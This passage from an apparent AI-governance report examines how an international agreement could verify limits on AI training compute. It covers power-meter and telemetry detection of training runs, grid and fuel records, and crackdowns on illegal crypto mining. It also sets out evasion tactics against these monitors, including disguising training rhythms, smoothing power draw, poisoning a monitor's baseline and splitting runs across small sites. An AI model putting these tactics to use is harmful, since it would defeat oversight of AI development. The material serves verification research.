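All these results assume a perfect meter. A 0.5% meter error and an independent 10% modeling error would combine to about 10.01%, so a perfect meter would only reduce the total to 10%. At a site with 100,000 chips, a verifier with a 10% error could miss the work of 10,000. In 30 days at 40% utilization, those chips could perform 10^25 FLOP, ten times MIRI's ceiling. Even if the 5.9% bound also held for H100s, the verifier could miss the full-speed output of 5,900 chips.

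Baker and colleagues list further unsolved problems. An operator could pad its declared program with calculations it never performs, so that the declared work seems to account for more of the site's energy use. It might also compress a job into fewer chip-hours while keeping the expected power pattern.

An operator could hide work more subtly when a meter reading has more than one explanation. Suppose one server's reading fits either 100 units of training or 200 of inference, while another's fits either 200 units of training or 100 of inference. The operator runs 200 units of inference on the first server and 200 of training on the second, but declares 100 units of training on the first and 100 of inference on the second. Both declarations fit the readings, but they leave out half the training and half the inference. Baker and colleagues would reject combinations of declarations that use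 the servers so inefficiently. That would work in this example, but a verifier would have to apply the rule to thousands of servers with many possible workloads.

### Recognizing training from its power pattern

During a large training run, the chips repeat a cycle of computing and exchanging results, typically about once a second, and their power use drops during each exchange. Power use during inference is less regular because requests arrive at random times. Ordinary billing meters would not show these regular drops because they usually record a total every 15 minutes or longer.

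Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, developed a program that follows the rhythm even as it speeds up and slows down. In simulated readings from a whole facility, the program detected at least 96% of training runs within five minutes, with a false alarm rate of 1%. The meter had to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. When the meter averaged each reading over a full second, the detection rate fell to 32%.

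They also simulated eight ways to hide the rhythm. The most effective varied the amount of work from one training step to the next and hid the rhythm in 73% of five-minute windows. But over a whole day, a test that combined the windows caught 87% of the runs disguised this way, with a false alarm rate of about 0.1%. The disguise made each operation less useful for learning, though it didn't slow the chips. In a small experiment with real training, the disguised run needed 93% more computing to reach the same result.

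These figures are promising, but they come from simulated data. Kimpson and colleagues based their model of training on published measurements, but they devised their model of inference themselves and have not checked it against a real facility. The smallest main training run they simulated used a fifth of the site's AI power, or about 20,000 chips at a site with 100,000. They also assumed that the declared work was mainly inference. If a site may legally do some training, a training rhythm in its power use doesn't show whether a run is too large.

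*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses data from counters inside real chips, which report power, temperature, memory use and six other signals once a second. Over 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip, a classifier separated training from other work with 98.2% accuracy and a false alarm rate of about 3%. The researchers then disguised training in various ways and tested each family of disguises on a classifier built without examples of that family. For five of the twenty families, the best classifier detected less than 90% of the disguised training. The operator controls the software that reads these counters, so the method needs chips that can prove their readings are genuine.

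Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this dependence by clamping a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They recorded 930 five-second samples, covering seventeen language models and twenty-five kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data. The clearest sign of training was a drop in power while the chip updated the model's weights, a step limited by memory speed.

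Four disguises reduced training speed by 28% to 69%. The classifier detected at least 99% of training under three of them, even without examples of that disguise in its own training data. The fourth mixed inference with a light form of training that adjusts only a small set of added numbers. Detection fell to between 48% and 88%, depending on the model, but rose to at least 98% when Gargiulo and Kulp added a rule that detects the brief power dip.

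High accuracy in one experiment doesn't guarantee that a classifier will work elsewhere. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested two published versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier on new recordings from an H200. One version mistook every sample of prefill (the stage of inference in which a model reads a prompt) for training. The other rarely made that mistake but completely missed a training run that shared the chip with inference. The two studies used different recording equipment, which may explain part of the failure, but an inspector would face such differences too.

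Scher and Thiergart suggested that classification might become feasible if the operator granted temporary access to its code, partly because inspectors could then collect correctly labeled examples. Kimpson has since tried a method that needs no examples of forbidden work. The inspector records the power patterns of the declared work on the operator's own chip and later flags anything that looks different. In his test, the method flagged at least 99.9% of the samples with hidden training. It also caught all 188 episodes of training that he had inserted into inference, typically within three seconds.

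The system raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, a site with 100,000 monitored chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. To reduce the number it has to investigate, a verifier could monitor a random sample of chips or respond only when many raise an alarm together. The false alarm rate during busy periods is largely unknown, because the chip was busy for only about half an hour of the test. An alarm would mean only that the work was undeclared, because the method reacted to non-AI work just as it did to training.

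The initial recordings used to set the monitor's alarm threshold are a serious weak point. Kimpson found that including 90 seconds of training in 28 minutes of these recordings completely hid one kind of training run, and the monitor raised no extra alarms that would have warned the inspector. The inspector therefore has to make sure no training takes place during the recordings, and later test the monitor with known examples of disguised training.

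Kimpson's experiment used one small model on one chip. Both his probe and the one Gargiulo and Kulp used also relied on the separate power cables of a plug-in card. Many large training servers use chips that draw power through a circuit board, so there is no cable to clamp.

### What smoothing and changing workloads do to the pattern

Large synchronized power swings are difficult for utilities to handle, so data center operators already have a legitimate reason to smooth their power draw, which also hides the rhythm of training from the grid. *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026) cites industry reports on both the swings and ways to reduce them.

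Smoothing out the swings in a training run's power draw takes little stored energy. Suppose a run draws 150 MW for 0.7 seconds and 105 MW for the next 0.3. A battery or bank of capacitors could make the load look constant by supplying 13.5 MW during the long phase and absorbing 31.5 MW during the short one. It would need to store only about 2.6 kWh, a small fraction of an electric car's battery capacity. The expensive part is the equipment that can handle 31.5 MW and switch between charging and discharging every second. The constant cycling would also waste energy and wear out the battery or capacitors.

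Kimpson and colleagues suggest putting a second meter between the energy store and the servers, or on the store itself, where the power flow would have the same rhythm as the servers' power use. If the store is inside the racks, the verifier has to move its meters there too. Smoothing makes it harder to recognize the work from a substation reading, but the total energy still includes the energy used by every hidden operation and the losses in the store.

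Some permitted equipment and work also produces regular power swings. The power controller in an A100 produces a swing every two or three seconds when the load varies, and large batches of inference can repeat regularly enough to resemble training. A verifier could list the known patterns at each facility and ignore them, but an operator who knew the list could adjust its training to match one of them. Changes in the declared work also cause false alarms. In one of Kimpson's checks, comparing against a reference recorded over a few minutes on one day flagged 29% of the same kind of inference on other days. A site with many models and frequent software updates would need many reference recordings, and inspectors would have to keep replacing them.

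### What the readings could give away

More detailed readings give the verifier more evidence, but they can also reveal more to a spy. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks that used physical signals from AI hardware to recover a model's structure, its internal numbers and users' text. Such attacks can also start from ordinary software access. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) reports a test on a shared A100 in which a program with no special privileges, running on one small part of the chip, could read the whole chip's power use.

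A substation meter reveals much less because it measures the combined power of thousands of chips. The details of separate customers' requests should largely average out. A synchronized training run doesn't, because its chips' power use rises and falls together. Two readings a second could reveal when the run started, how often it crashed and how long each step took. A rival could then estimate the operations per step from the step time and the number of chips. That number depends on both the size of the model and the amount of data per step, so the rival would need other information to work out either one.

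The verifier can limit the risk by collecting only the detail it needs to check each claim. Averages over 15 minutes are enough to check a power ceiling. Workload classification needs more detailed readings, but these could stay inside a sealed device at the site, which would report only whether there was an alarm. The operator would still want to inspect the device, because a compromised one could secretly transmit other information through the timing of its alarms.

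Gargiulo and Kulp's results suggest that the fastest measurements may not be necessary. They sampled the current 10 million times a second, but accuracy changed little when they kept only one reading in 256. A slower probe might reduce the leak without losing much evidence, though even 39,000 readings a second could still reveal a lot.

### What MIRI's design uses beside power data

A 2026 design from MIRI relies much less on power measurements. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya argues that knowing the total amount of training, or the split between training and inference, isn't enough to verify many of the rules states might want. For example, a power meter couldn't verify a rule that only approved models may run, because an approved model and a forbidden one could produce the same reading.

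The design uses network taps, which copy the data traveling between servers. The taps turn each record into a hash, a short digital fingerprint that doesn't reveal the data, and sign the hash. The verifier receives only the hashes, and the operator keeps the records. Later, the verifier chooses some hashes at random, and the operator has to load the matching records into an isolated computing room. Machines there rerun the work, check that the results match, and release only the facts both sides agreed to disclose.

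Guards, cameras and random inspections protect the equipment, and memory wipes are meant to remove hidden programs and data. Physical sensors monitor for radio signals or sound that could carry secrets out of isolated areas, but they don't measure computing. Cankaya wants the whole system to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. The design is still a working draft, and Cankaya asks security experts to find its mistakes, so nobody yet knows whether it would withstand a determined state.

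Power meters could cover one gap in this design by detecting servers that have no network tap, since those servers still need electricity. A server with eight H100s draws about 10 kW, which would show clearly on a rack meter. But on a 150 MW substation meter with an error of 0.5%, more than 70 such servers could go unnoticed.

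## Could grid and fuel records expose an undeclared site?

The utility that supplies an undeclared site meters its electricity, and the companies that built its power lines or deliver its gas keep records too. A 500 MW site would be one of its local utility's largest customers, though it is far too small to find in the national electricity statistics of China or the United States. The main difficulty is getting the local records, because the state hiding the site usually controls them.

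### From the connection request to the monthly bill

Grid records begin years before the site uses any power. The developer asks the utility for a connection of a certain size, and the grid operator works out which lines and transformers to add. Some of this becomes public. MISO, which runs the grid in much of the central United States, has announced large new loads, and Epoch AI has used those announcements.

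An American data center normally needs an air quality permit for its diesel backup generators, and the permit lists their number and size. Their total capacity often matches the site's peak power, but at the largest AI sites it is increasingly well below the peak. Gas turbines need a permit too. Permit applications can include blueprints, the address and the owner's name. Epoch AI warns that plans change after a permit is issued and that some local governments don't put permits online.

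Baker and colleagues also suggest using suppliers' public statements and private documents to find hidden sites, since a data center needs many specialized components besides chips. If the site generates its own power, the turbine maker has a record of the order and the delivery address. Three companies from the United States, Germany and Japan make most of the world's large gas turbines, so their governments could ask them about exports, though this wouldn't cover turbines made in China.

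| Record | What it can show | Who can usually get it |
|---|---|---|
| Air, water and building permits | Generators, turbines, buildings, owner | Anyone, in much of the United States; elsewhere often only the state |
| Connection requests | Planned megawatts, years ahead | The utility and grid operator, which may publish totals |
| Substation and transmission works | Approximate size of the supply | Anyone with satellite images; the plans need cooperation |
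| Bills and hourly meter readings | Actual load | The utility; a foreign verifier needs cooperation or espionage |
| Regional demand | A large change in a province's load | Anyone, if the state publishes honest figures |
| Turbine and transformer orders | Capacity of the site's power supply | The maker and its government |
| Gas deliveries | Output of an on-site power plant | The pipeline company; a foreign verifier needs cooperation or espionage |

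Scher and colleagues expect states to share electricity data more readily than other intelligence because it is generally less sensitive. That may be true of monthly totals, but hourly readings from every substation would help a rival locate arms factories and choose which parts of the grid to attack. A state might therefore agree to share only the records of very large customers.

Wasil and colleagues suggest that a verifier that can neither negotiate access to the records nor steal them could measure grid activity with its own devices. For example, a magnetic sensor near a power line can track the current in it. But someone has to place the sensor there, so the verifier must already suspect that line.

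### Reporting duties that already exist

Some governments already collect part of this information for other reasons. An EU regulation adopted in 2024 requires data centers with at least 500 kW of installed IT power, enough for about 340 H100s, to report their energy and water use every year. That threshold is low enough for most of the agreements discussed here. However, the EU publishes only country totals, and the regulation exempts data centers that serve only defense or civil protection. A secret government project would probably claim that exemption.

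The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) surveys utilities and power plants. Utilities report their sales by state and broad class of customer, so a data center's consumption is hidden in a commercial or industrial total. The power plant survey is more useful because it lists individual generators at plants of 1 MW or more. But it covers only grid-connected plants, so it omits a data center that runs entirely on its own turbines.

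In early 2024 the US Energy Information Administration began an emergency survey that required cryptocurrency miners to report their electricity use. Miners sued, and within weeks the agency dropped the survey and agreed to destroy the answers it had received. An AI compute agreement that relied on such surveys would need a firmer legal basis in each country.

### Half a gigawatt in a national total

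A constant load of 500 MW uses

500 MW × 8,760 hours ≈ 4.4 TWh a year

where 1 TWh is a billion kWh. To see how this compares with whole countries and provinces, it helps to look at a study of cryptocurrency mining, in which computers compete to solve mathematical puzzles and the winners earn coins. George, Han and Salvo (2026), in *The Challenge of Regulating Dirty New Industries*, estimate how much electricity China saved by banning mining in 2021. Their percentages imply that China used about 9,500 TWh a year. The table converts their figures into average loads and adds Iran, using an official estimate discussed below, and an imaginary substation.

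| Area | Average load without the site | 500 MW as a share of that load |
|---|---|---|
| China | 1,090 GW | 0.05% |
| United States, 2022 | 520 GW | 0.1% |
| Iran | 40 GW | 1.3% |
| Average Chinese mining province | 32 GW | 1.6% |
| Substation that carried 200 MW | 0.2 GW | 250% |

China and the United States have both increased their consumption since then, so the shares in the first two rows are now a little smaller.

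A national energy balance probably wouldn't expose an undeclared site. It compares the electricity a country generates and imports with the electricity it uses, exports and loses on the way, so a hidden load would appear as a gap between the two totals. But if China's grid loses 5% of its power, the losses come to about 475 TWh a year, and a 1% error in that figure is larger than the site's annual consumption. The state could also prevent a gap by counting the site's electricity under heavy industry.

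Wasil and colleagues cite as a precedent economists who compared China's reported growth with its energy use and suggested that the growth figures were exaggerated. That comparison works for errors that affect a whole economy, but it would not reveal a change of 0.05%.

Provincial figures are better, though probably still not good enough. Four provinces hosted nearly 90% of China's bitcoin mining before the ban. George and colleagues compared the change in their electricity use with the change in other provinces, and found that the ban cut consumption in each mining province by an average of 1,170 GWh a month, or about 5%. That is equivalent to a constant load of 1,600 MW, more than three times the size of the hypothetical site. They also knew when the ban began and which provinces to look at. An analyst searching for one new data center would know neither, and a new smelter or a hot summer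 could easily change a province's demand by more than the 1.6% or so that the site would add.

Knowing exactly when a load changed isn't enough to measure the change precisely in national electricity data. At a known minute on 15 September 2022, Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, switched to a method that needs almost no computing. George and colleagues estimate that American electricity use then fell by between 6.8 and 16.6 GW, depending on the length of the comparison period. The difference between those estimates is about twenty times the load of a 500 MW site.

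A large new load can be detected at the substation without statistical analysis. A substation whose load jumps from 200 to 700 MW needs new transformers and probably a new transmission line, which the utility's engineers have to plan. A verifier with readings from every large substation could list the increases that declared customers don't account for.

### Smelters, and sites with their own power plants

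The verifier would then have to find out what is causing each increase. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest looking in utility records for a high, continuous load that changes little between day and night. Most commercial buildings don't fit this pattern, but aluminum smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants and legal cryptocurrency mines do. The EIA has identified 137 such mines in the United States, with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW and individual sites of up to 500 MW.

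At 10 MW, this leaves far too many candidates. At 500 MW, a utility probably has few enough customers for an analyst to check each one, and heavy industry is fairly easy to check because it moves a lot of material. Making a kilogram of aluminum takes about 14 kWh, so a smelter that used 4.4 TWh a year would produce roughly 310,000 tonnes. It would ship about 850 tonnes of metal a day and take in nearly twice that weight of alumina, its raw material. If a supposed smelter uses that much electricity but has no such traffic, inspectors should visit it. A chip factory is harder to check this way because its products are light.

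Off-grid generation keeps a site out of utility records. Koopmanschap and Barten consider it a relatively straightforward way to avoid power monitoring at any scale. They add that policies encouraging data centers to generate their own power could make off-grid generation look normal, as xAI's turbines in Memphis already have to some extent.

But the site would still need fuel. Gas turbines that turn 40% of the fuel's energy into electricity would need 1,250 MW of gas to produce 500 MW, which is about 3 million cubic meters a day, or 1.1 billion a year. Delivering it as liquefied gas would take more than 100 tanker trucks a day, so the site would almost certainly need a pipeline, which the pipeline company would meter. A coal plant of the same size would burn around 5,000 tonnes a day, roughly a trainload.

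Nuclear power avoids these deliveries, since a reactor like those on aircraft carriers can run for years without refueling. Scher and Thiergart note that the reactors on some carriers can produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts of electricity, and conclude that a state may be able to generate substantial power covertly. But few states can build such a reactor, and it would attract the attention of intelligence services that already watch nuclear programs.

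### What the hunts for illegal miners found

Several governments have spent years looking for hidden computers that use a lot of power. Their targets were mostly small cryptocurrency mines that stole electricity or ran without a license.

Malaysia allows cryptocurrency mining if the operator pays its electricity bills and taxes. Its national utility, TNB, identified 13,827 premises that stole power for mining between 2020 and August 2025, at a cost of RM4.57 billion ($1.1 billion), according to The Block's *Malaysia uncovers $1 billion in power theft losses from illegal crypto mining* (2025). The Vibes' *TNB reports RM4.57 billion loss from illegal electricity use in cryptocurrency mining* describes how TNB detects theft partly by metering the transformers that serve a neighborhood. If a transformer delivers much more energy than the customers' meters record, somebody is probably bypassing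 a meter.

Police then search the area. The Star's *Bitcoin miners hunted after stealing US$1bil of electricity from Malaysian grid* (2025) describes drones that look for unexpected heat, handheld sensors that detect irregular power use, and calls from residents. Some callers complained of strange bird noises, which were recordings miners played to mask the sound of their machines. Other miners installed heat shields or moved between empty buildings.

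These methods can find very small loads. In July 2026, police in Johor seized 71 Bitcoin miners from three houses and a shop. The machines had been running for about a month and had cost TNB RM67,502, according to Malay Mail's *Johor police arrest three, seize 71 Bitcoin mining machines* (2026). Assuming a price of RM0.45 per kWh, the four premises together drew about 205 kW, or about 50 kW each. An AI site drawing 50 kW would hold fewer than 30 H100s.

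The total load is also small. Malaysia has seized more than 75,000 machines since 2022, according to The Star's *Over 75,000 crypto mining machines seized, 629 arrested since 2022* (2026). If they resembled the ones in Johor, they would have drawn about 220 MW, less than half as much as one 500 MW data center. Nobody knows how many machines the searches missed, but the electricity theft has continued. In May 2026 a deputy minister put the annual loss at RM700 million, according to Malay Mail's *Bitcoin mining electricity theft costs Malaysia RM700m a year, says deputy minister* (2026). At the same assumed price, that equals a constant load of about 180 MW.

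In Kuwait, cryptocurrency miners stood out in the local consumption figures. The electricity ministry said that around 100 homes in the Al-Wafrah area housed mines and that some used up to 20 times the normal amount of power. After raids in April 2025, the area's consumption fell by 55%, according to The Star's *Kuwait cracks down on cryptocurrency mining amid power crisis* (2025). If the raids caused the whole drop, the miners had been using more electricity than everyone else in the area combined. No good estimate exists of how much power miners use across Kuwait, so the ministry can't say what share of them it caught.

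Iran offers the best evidence on what a search can miss. Tavanir, the state electricity company, said it had seized more than 240,000 cryptocurrency mining machines in three years, with a combined load of about 800 MW. It estimated that 700,000 more were still running and drawing about 2,000 MW, according to Iran International's *Iran says 240,000 cryptocurrency mining rigs seized in crackdown*. On those figures, the campaign had found just over a quarter of the machines. Seizures later slowed. Kayhan's *بازگشت برق ۲۲۰ هزار خانوار به شبکه با کشف ۲۲ هزار ماینر* reports 19,500 in one year and 22,000 in part of the next, each about 3% of the machines thought to be running.

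Tavanir's estimate of the hidden total deserves some suspicion, because a utility that cannot prevent blackouts has a reason to blame miners. It has offered two pieces of evidence. Iran International's *Crypto mining accounts for up to 20% of Iran's power shortage* (2025) reports that national demand fell by 2,400 MW during an internet outage linked to the 2025 conflict with Israel, and that Tavanir attributed the fall to more than 900,000 illegal machines going offline. Miners do need a connection, but wars also close offices and factories, so the machines may account for only part of the drop. The second piece of evidence is in Kayhan's report, which says demand between 1 and 6 a.m. had grown by more than 10% and attributes much of the growth to miners. A hidden computing load is easier to detect at those hours because it keeps running while most other customers sleep.

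Tavanir admits that miners are hard to identify in large industrial areas, where heavy power use is normal. It relies heavily on the public and pays for tips. In Ahvaz, residents complained about voltage drops, and the local utility found 108 machines in an abandoned factory. The government was still offering rewards in June 2026, according to Combs's *Illegal crypto mining burdening electricity grid, Iranian authorities warn* (2026). On 2 December, Prime's *В Иране признали незаконным майнинг криптовалюты без разрешения властей* (2026) reported that parliament had amended the law to make mining without a permit illegal.

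### When the state protects the site

A 500 MW AI data center should in some respects be easier to find than an illegal mine. It would draw as much power as 10,000 of the premises in the Johor raid, and its power supply would be far more conspicuous. Unlike a mine in an empty shop, it couldn't move when the police came near.

But comparing transformer and customer meters detects theft, and a state project would have no reason to steal electricity. It would pay for what it used, so the readings would match. An internet outage wouldn't reveal it either, since a training run can continue without an outside connection. The verifier would have to find out what each large customer uses its electricity for, which the Malaysian method largely doesn't require.

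The bigger difference is that the searchers in all three countries had state backing, so they could read the utility's records, enter buildings and pay informants. A foreign verifier has none of these powers unless the agreement grants them, and an engineer who reported a secret government site would risk prison rather than collect a reward.

Iran's energy ministry may have found an illegal cryptocurrency mine in 2021 but been unable to close it because another part of the state protected it. The Middle East Forum's *How Iran's Cryptocurrency Gamble Empowers the Revolutionary Guards and Drains the State* claims that when the ministry tried to close the mine, the Revolutionary Guards, a powerful branch of Iran's armed forces, resisted with weapons. It also says the energy ministry asked the intelligence ministry for help and received no answer. The Middle East Forum campaigns against Iran's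 government, so its account needs independent confirmation.

The same account says that a 2022 law allowed military institutions to set up private electricity connections. A verifier that saw only the utility's customer records could easily miss a data center on such a connection. The verifier would also need readings from the transmission substations that feed military sites, and those are probably the readings a government would be least willing to share.

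## How might a covert project make itself harder to detect, and at what cost?

A state could hide a large data center underground, underwater, or inside a plant that already uses a lot of power. It could also spread the work over many small data centers. Wasil et al. and Baker et al. discuss these options in general terms. Each option weakens some of the evidence but leaves the rest, and most cost more and involve more people than an ordinary data center would.

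| Way of hiding | Evidence it weakens | Evidence that remains | Burden on the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building underground | Photographs of the building | Heat outlets, power supply, excavated rock | Higher cost, slower work, more builders |
| Building underwater | Photographs of the building | Cables, ships, suppliers' records | Few firms know how; repairs are difficult |
| Releasing heat into a large body of water | Fans and cooling towers, thermal images of them | Warm water, pumps, power supply | Large waterworks on a shore |
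| Siting in a power plant or heavy industry | Utility records, unusual heat | Fuel or electricity that the plant's output doesn't explain | Lost output, many outside witnesses |
| Dividing among small sites | Every physical signal at any one site | Total chips, purchases, staff, network links | Less efficient training, more places to protect |

### Hiding one large site

Rock blocks a satellite's view of an underground data center, but it can't absorb the heat for long. In a year, a 100 MW site releases enough heat to warm a cube of granite more than 500 m on each side by 10 °C, but heat spreads only about ten meters through rock in that time. The site therefore needs about as much cooling capacity at the surface as an above-ground data center of the same power.

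The digging is also hard to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of 2,000 square meters for a 10 MW data center implies 20,000 for a 100 MW one. Excavating halls of that area to a height of 6 m would produce over 300,000 tonnes of rock, or about 16,000 truckloads. An analyst might mistake the work for a mine or a road tunnel, but would still have a site to monitor.

An underwater data center is harder to photograph, and Baker and colleagues accept that inspectors would struggle to find a secret one. But they note that the state might have to hire one of the few companies that have built such a facility. A verifier's intelligence service could watch those companies, or a whistleblower program could reach their staff. A state that foresaw this might build underground or disguise the site instead, but Baker and colleagues expect those options to cost more and need more accomplices too.

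A site that discharges its heat into a lake or the sea needs no fans or towers, but it still warms the water. It can make the warming harder to detect by spreading the heat through more water, which requires bigger pumps and pipes. Limiting the warming to 1 °C at a 100 MW site takes 24 cubic meters of water a second, the flow of a small river and ten times the amount needed for 10 °C. Thermal images can't distinguish the warm water once it mixes, but a boat or buoy can measure its temperature directly where the verifier has access. The site also has to be near the shore, so the verifier has a much smaller area to search than a whole country.

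A data center inside a power plant would be harder to detect, because its electricity need not pass through a public meter and its heat is small compared with the plant's own. A plant that produces 1,000 MW of electricity at 40% efficiency already releases 1,500 MW of heat, so a hidden 100 MW data center would add only about 7%.

The verifier would do better to compare the fuel the plant burns with the electricity it sends out. A large coal plant typically uses 5 to 8% of its output to run its own equipment, so an extra 100 MW would more than double that share. An extra 10 MW would probably be smaller than the uncertainty in the coal's energy content. A similar comparison works for a smelter. One that diverted 100 MW to computing would make about 63,000 tonnes less aluminum a year than its electricity use implied.

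Both comparisons need records that the inspected state controls. Inspectors with access to the plant could look for the data center directly. Baker and colleagues recommend copying the IAEA's practice of checking a facility's design, including during construction, to make sure it has no hidden rooms. Scher and Thiergart advise against putting AI data centers on sensitive military sites, because even a lawful one would be hard to inspect there.

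Any of these projects also needs people who can keep a secret. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, and those lists probably leave out the workers who built and maintained the data centers. A covert project would presumably use a smaller, closely watched team. It may need fewer engineers as AI takes over more of their work, but it would still need people to build the data center and replace broken servers.

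Wasil and colleagues compare a set of verification methods to slices of Swiss cheese, in which each slice covers holes in the others. The underwater example supports this, since avoiding the satellite exposes the project to informants. But some methods share a weakness. A state that can falsify a power plant's fuel records can probably falsify its electricity records too, and the two sets would then agree.

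### Splitting the project

The methods above assume that a dangerous project needs at least one large site. This used to be a safe assumption, because chips had to exchange results about once a second, and links fast enough for that were practical only inside a data center or between a few well-connected ones.

Newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model alone for many steps. The sites then exchange compressed summaries of what changed and average the results. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) reports that such methods often make these exchanges up to 500 times less frequent, which could make ordinary internet connections sufficient. A covert state project would almost certainly use what the paper calls "distributed" training, in which one organization coordinates the sites, rather than "decentralized" training, in which volunteers contribute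 computers without a central coordinator.

Companies have lawful reasons to develop distributed training. One location may not have enough power for the largest training runs, and Kryś and colleagues note that OpenAI and Google have already used several data centers to train a single model. *Pooling Europe's compute* (Andersson Lipcsey and Negele, 2026) presents distributed training as a way for Europe to build advanced AI despite its scattered chips and limited power at any one site. The methods will therefore probably keep improving even if nobody wants to evade an agreement, and a network of medium-sized AI sites won't be suspicious in itself.

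So far, distributed training experiments are much smaller than the largest conventional training runs. By mid-2025, startups had trained models with about 10 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) using chips on different continents, though the models did worse on tests than others of similar size. The largest published run in 2026 trained Covenant-72B, a model with 72.7 billion parameters, and used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about half the ceiling in MIRI's draft agreement. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) reports that the model matched Llama-2-70B, which Meta released in 2023.

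In conventional training, one broken chip can halt the whole run. Google DeepMind's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a way to avoid this by letting groups of chips train independently and merging results from whichever groups are ready. In a simulation of 2.4 million chips with frequent failures, dividing them into 16 groups raised the share of time spent on useful work from 40% to 86%. In real but much smaller experiments, the models were about as good as conventionally trained ones. Google DeepMind designed the method to handle hardware failures, but it would also let a covert run continue after inspectors had closed one of its sites.

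### What splitting costs

Rahman, who works at MIRI, simulated a developer trying to evade MIRI's draft agreement. Every site stayed below the draft's registration limit of 16 H100s, used an ordinary internet connection and could run for up to two years. He estimates that the developer could pass 10^24 FLOP with about $1.6 million of hardware, 10^25 with $31 million and 10^26 with $3.8 billion. The basic finding is more credible because MIRI had no obvious reason to exaggerate a weakness in its own proposal.

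The last tenfold increase in computing costs more than a hundred times as much. As the number of sites grows, their copies of the model diverge more, so averaging them wastes more of the work. Small sites also can't hold a large model, so the developer has to train a small one for longer than is efficient. Rahman estimates that his 10^26 FLOP run would produce a model only as good as one from an efficient conventional run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

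One site running for two years at 40% utilization could perform 10^26 FLOP with about 4,000 H100s. At Rahman's prices, these chips would cost about $200 million, so staying below the registration limit would make the hardware nearly twenty times as expensive. A wealthy state might pay that, but it would have to obtain and hide many more chips.

These figures become less reliable as the runs get larger. Rahman based his main efficiency estimates on experiments with at most 16 copies of a model, then extrapolated to as many as 250 times that number. He also assumed that the developer had enough good training data, which may not be true for the largest runs. He thinks the thresholds are well within reach, but is very uncertain about the exact values above 10^26 FLOP.

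A state could reduce the loss by using fewer and larger sites. Scher and Thiergart give the example of dividing 100,000 H100s among 20 data centers, and argue that a state willing to break an agreement could easily afford to do this even if it added 30% to the cost. They estimate that each site would draw about 6 MW, which seems to cover only the servers. Cooling and other equipment would raise that to 9 to 10 MW. The image classifier described earlier missed every data center below about that size in its small sample.

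*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls the physical detectability of large training runs the "foundational premise" of governing AI through compute, and warns that it could erode within a decade. It also cites an even more skeptical view that AI computing is just distributed computing, and that governing it would require unrealistic control over computers in general.

The erosion seems to have happened already for a limit as low as MIRI's, at least where the verifier relies on satellites and power records. But distributed training needs at least as many chips as training at a single site, and usually more, as Rahman's figures show. Kryś and colleagues also expect whoever has the most computing power to keep the lead. The skeptics' argument is therefore much stronger against looking for buildings than against tracking chips.

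### How a verifier could catch a divided project

A site with 16 H100s draws only about 30 kW, so a foreign verifier would need evidence other than its power use or heat.

MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) argues that if states registered nearly all existing chips at the start, as its draft requires, few would be left for a secret network. Registration works better against a distributed project than a concentrated one because distributed training needs extra chips. However, a state could evade it by hiding a large stock of chips before the count, and older chips generally can't be refitted to report their location.

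MIRI has also changed its definition of a cluster that must be registered. The original definition counted only computing speed, so a site could stay below the limit while having enough memory for a much larger model. The new one also covers any cluster with more memory than 16 H100s. MIRI said in April 2026 that this would nearly double the cost of evasion, but in a fuller analysis in May, Rahman estimated an increase of about 50% for a run of 10^25 FLOP. Both say the evader would need five times as many sites.

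Spreading a project across more sites involves more technicians, landlords and suppliers, any of whom might report it. MIRI expects tens of thousands of sites and considers it impossible to guarantee that nobody who visits them would report the network. That would be persuasive for the largest runs, but in Rahman's simulation, exceeding MIRI's own ceiling took only a handful of sites, which a small and loyal team could maintain. Whistleblowers are therefore least useful against the smallest forbidden runs, which are also the hardest to detect by their power or heat.

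Evidence found at one site may lead inspectors to others. Since the newer training methods can tolerate the loss of a site, Rahman recommends inspecting the suspected sites at the same time. Investigators could also trace spending. Hundreds of millions of dollars spent on chips would stand out in a private company's accounts, though a government could probably hide the same sum in a military budget.

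Rahman rates both whistleblower programs and chip registration with location checks as highly effective against companies and other private groups. He rates none of his recommended measures above medium against a state. Whistleblower programs rate low there because one country's program can't easily protect insiders in another. He rates monitoring internet traffic very low against both states and private groups. These ratings are his judgments rather than test results, but they suggest that a verifier dealing with a rival government would need several measures at once.

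A verifier also has to stop declared sites from joining a secret training run. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the data that can leave a group of chips to an amount that is enough to send answers to users but too little to exchange training results efficiently. This safeguard would have been stronger a few years ago. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites research showing that large-scale training can now work with about a hundredth of the bandwidth between chips, so the limit would have to be much tighter and might start to interfere with ordinary use.

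### Size, speed and visibility

A project can also become less visible by working more slowly, since doubling the length of a run halves the number of chips it needs. The table extends the earlier example of a 30-day run of 10^26 FLOP to longer runs at one site, again assuming 40% utilization.

| Length of run | H100 chips | Facility power |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 100,000 | 175–205 MW |
| 6 months | 16,000 | 28–33 MW |
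| 1 year | 8,000 | 14–16 MW |
| 2 years | 4,000 | 7–8 MW |

A project that took two years would be hard to find by satellite even at a single site. But informants, inspectors and intelligence services would have 24 times as long to discover it as they would a one-month project. A faster project would need more equipment, more money and either a larger site or more sites. The best choice for the hider depends on whether the verifier is better at detecting large projects or at catching leaks from long ones, which the next section examines using estimates of detection probability.

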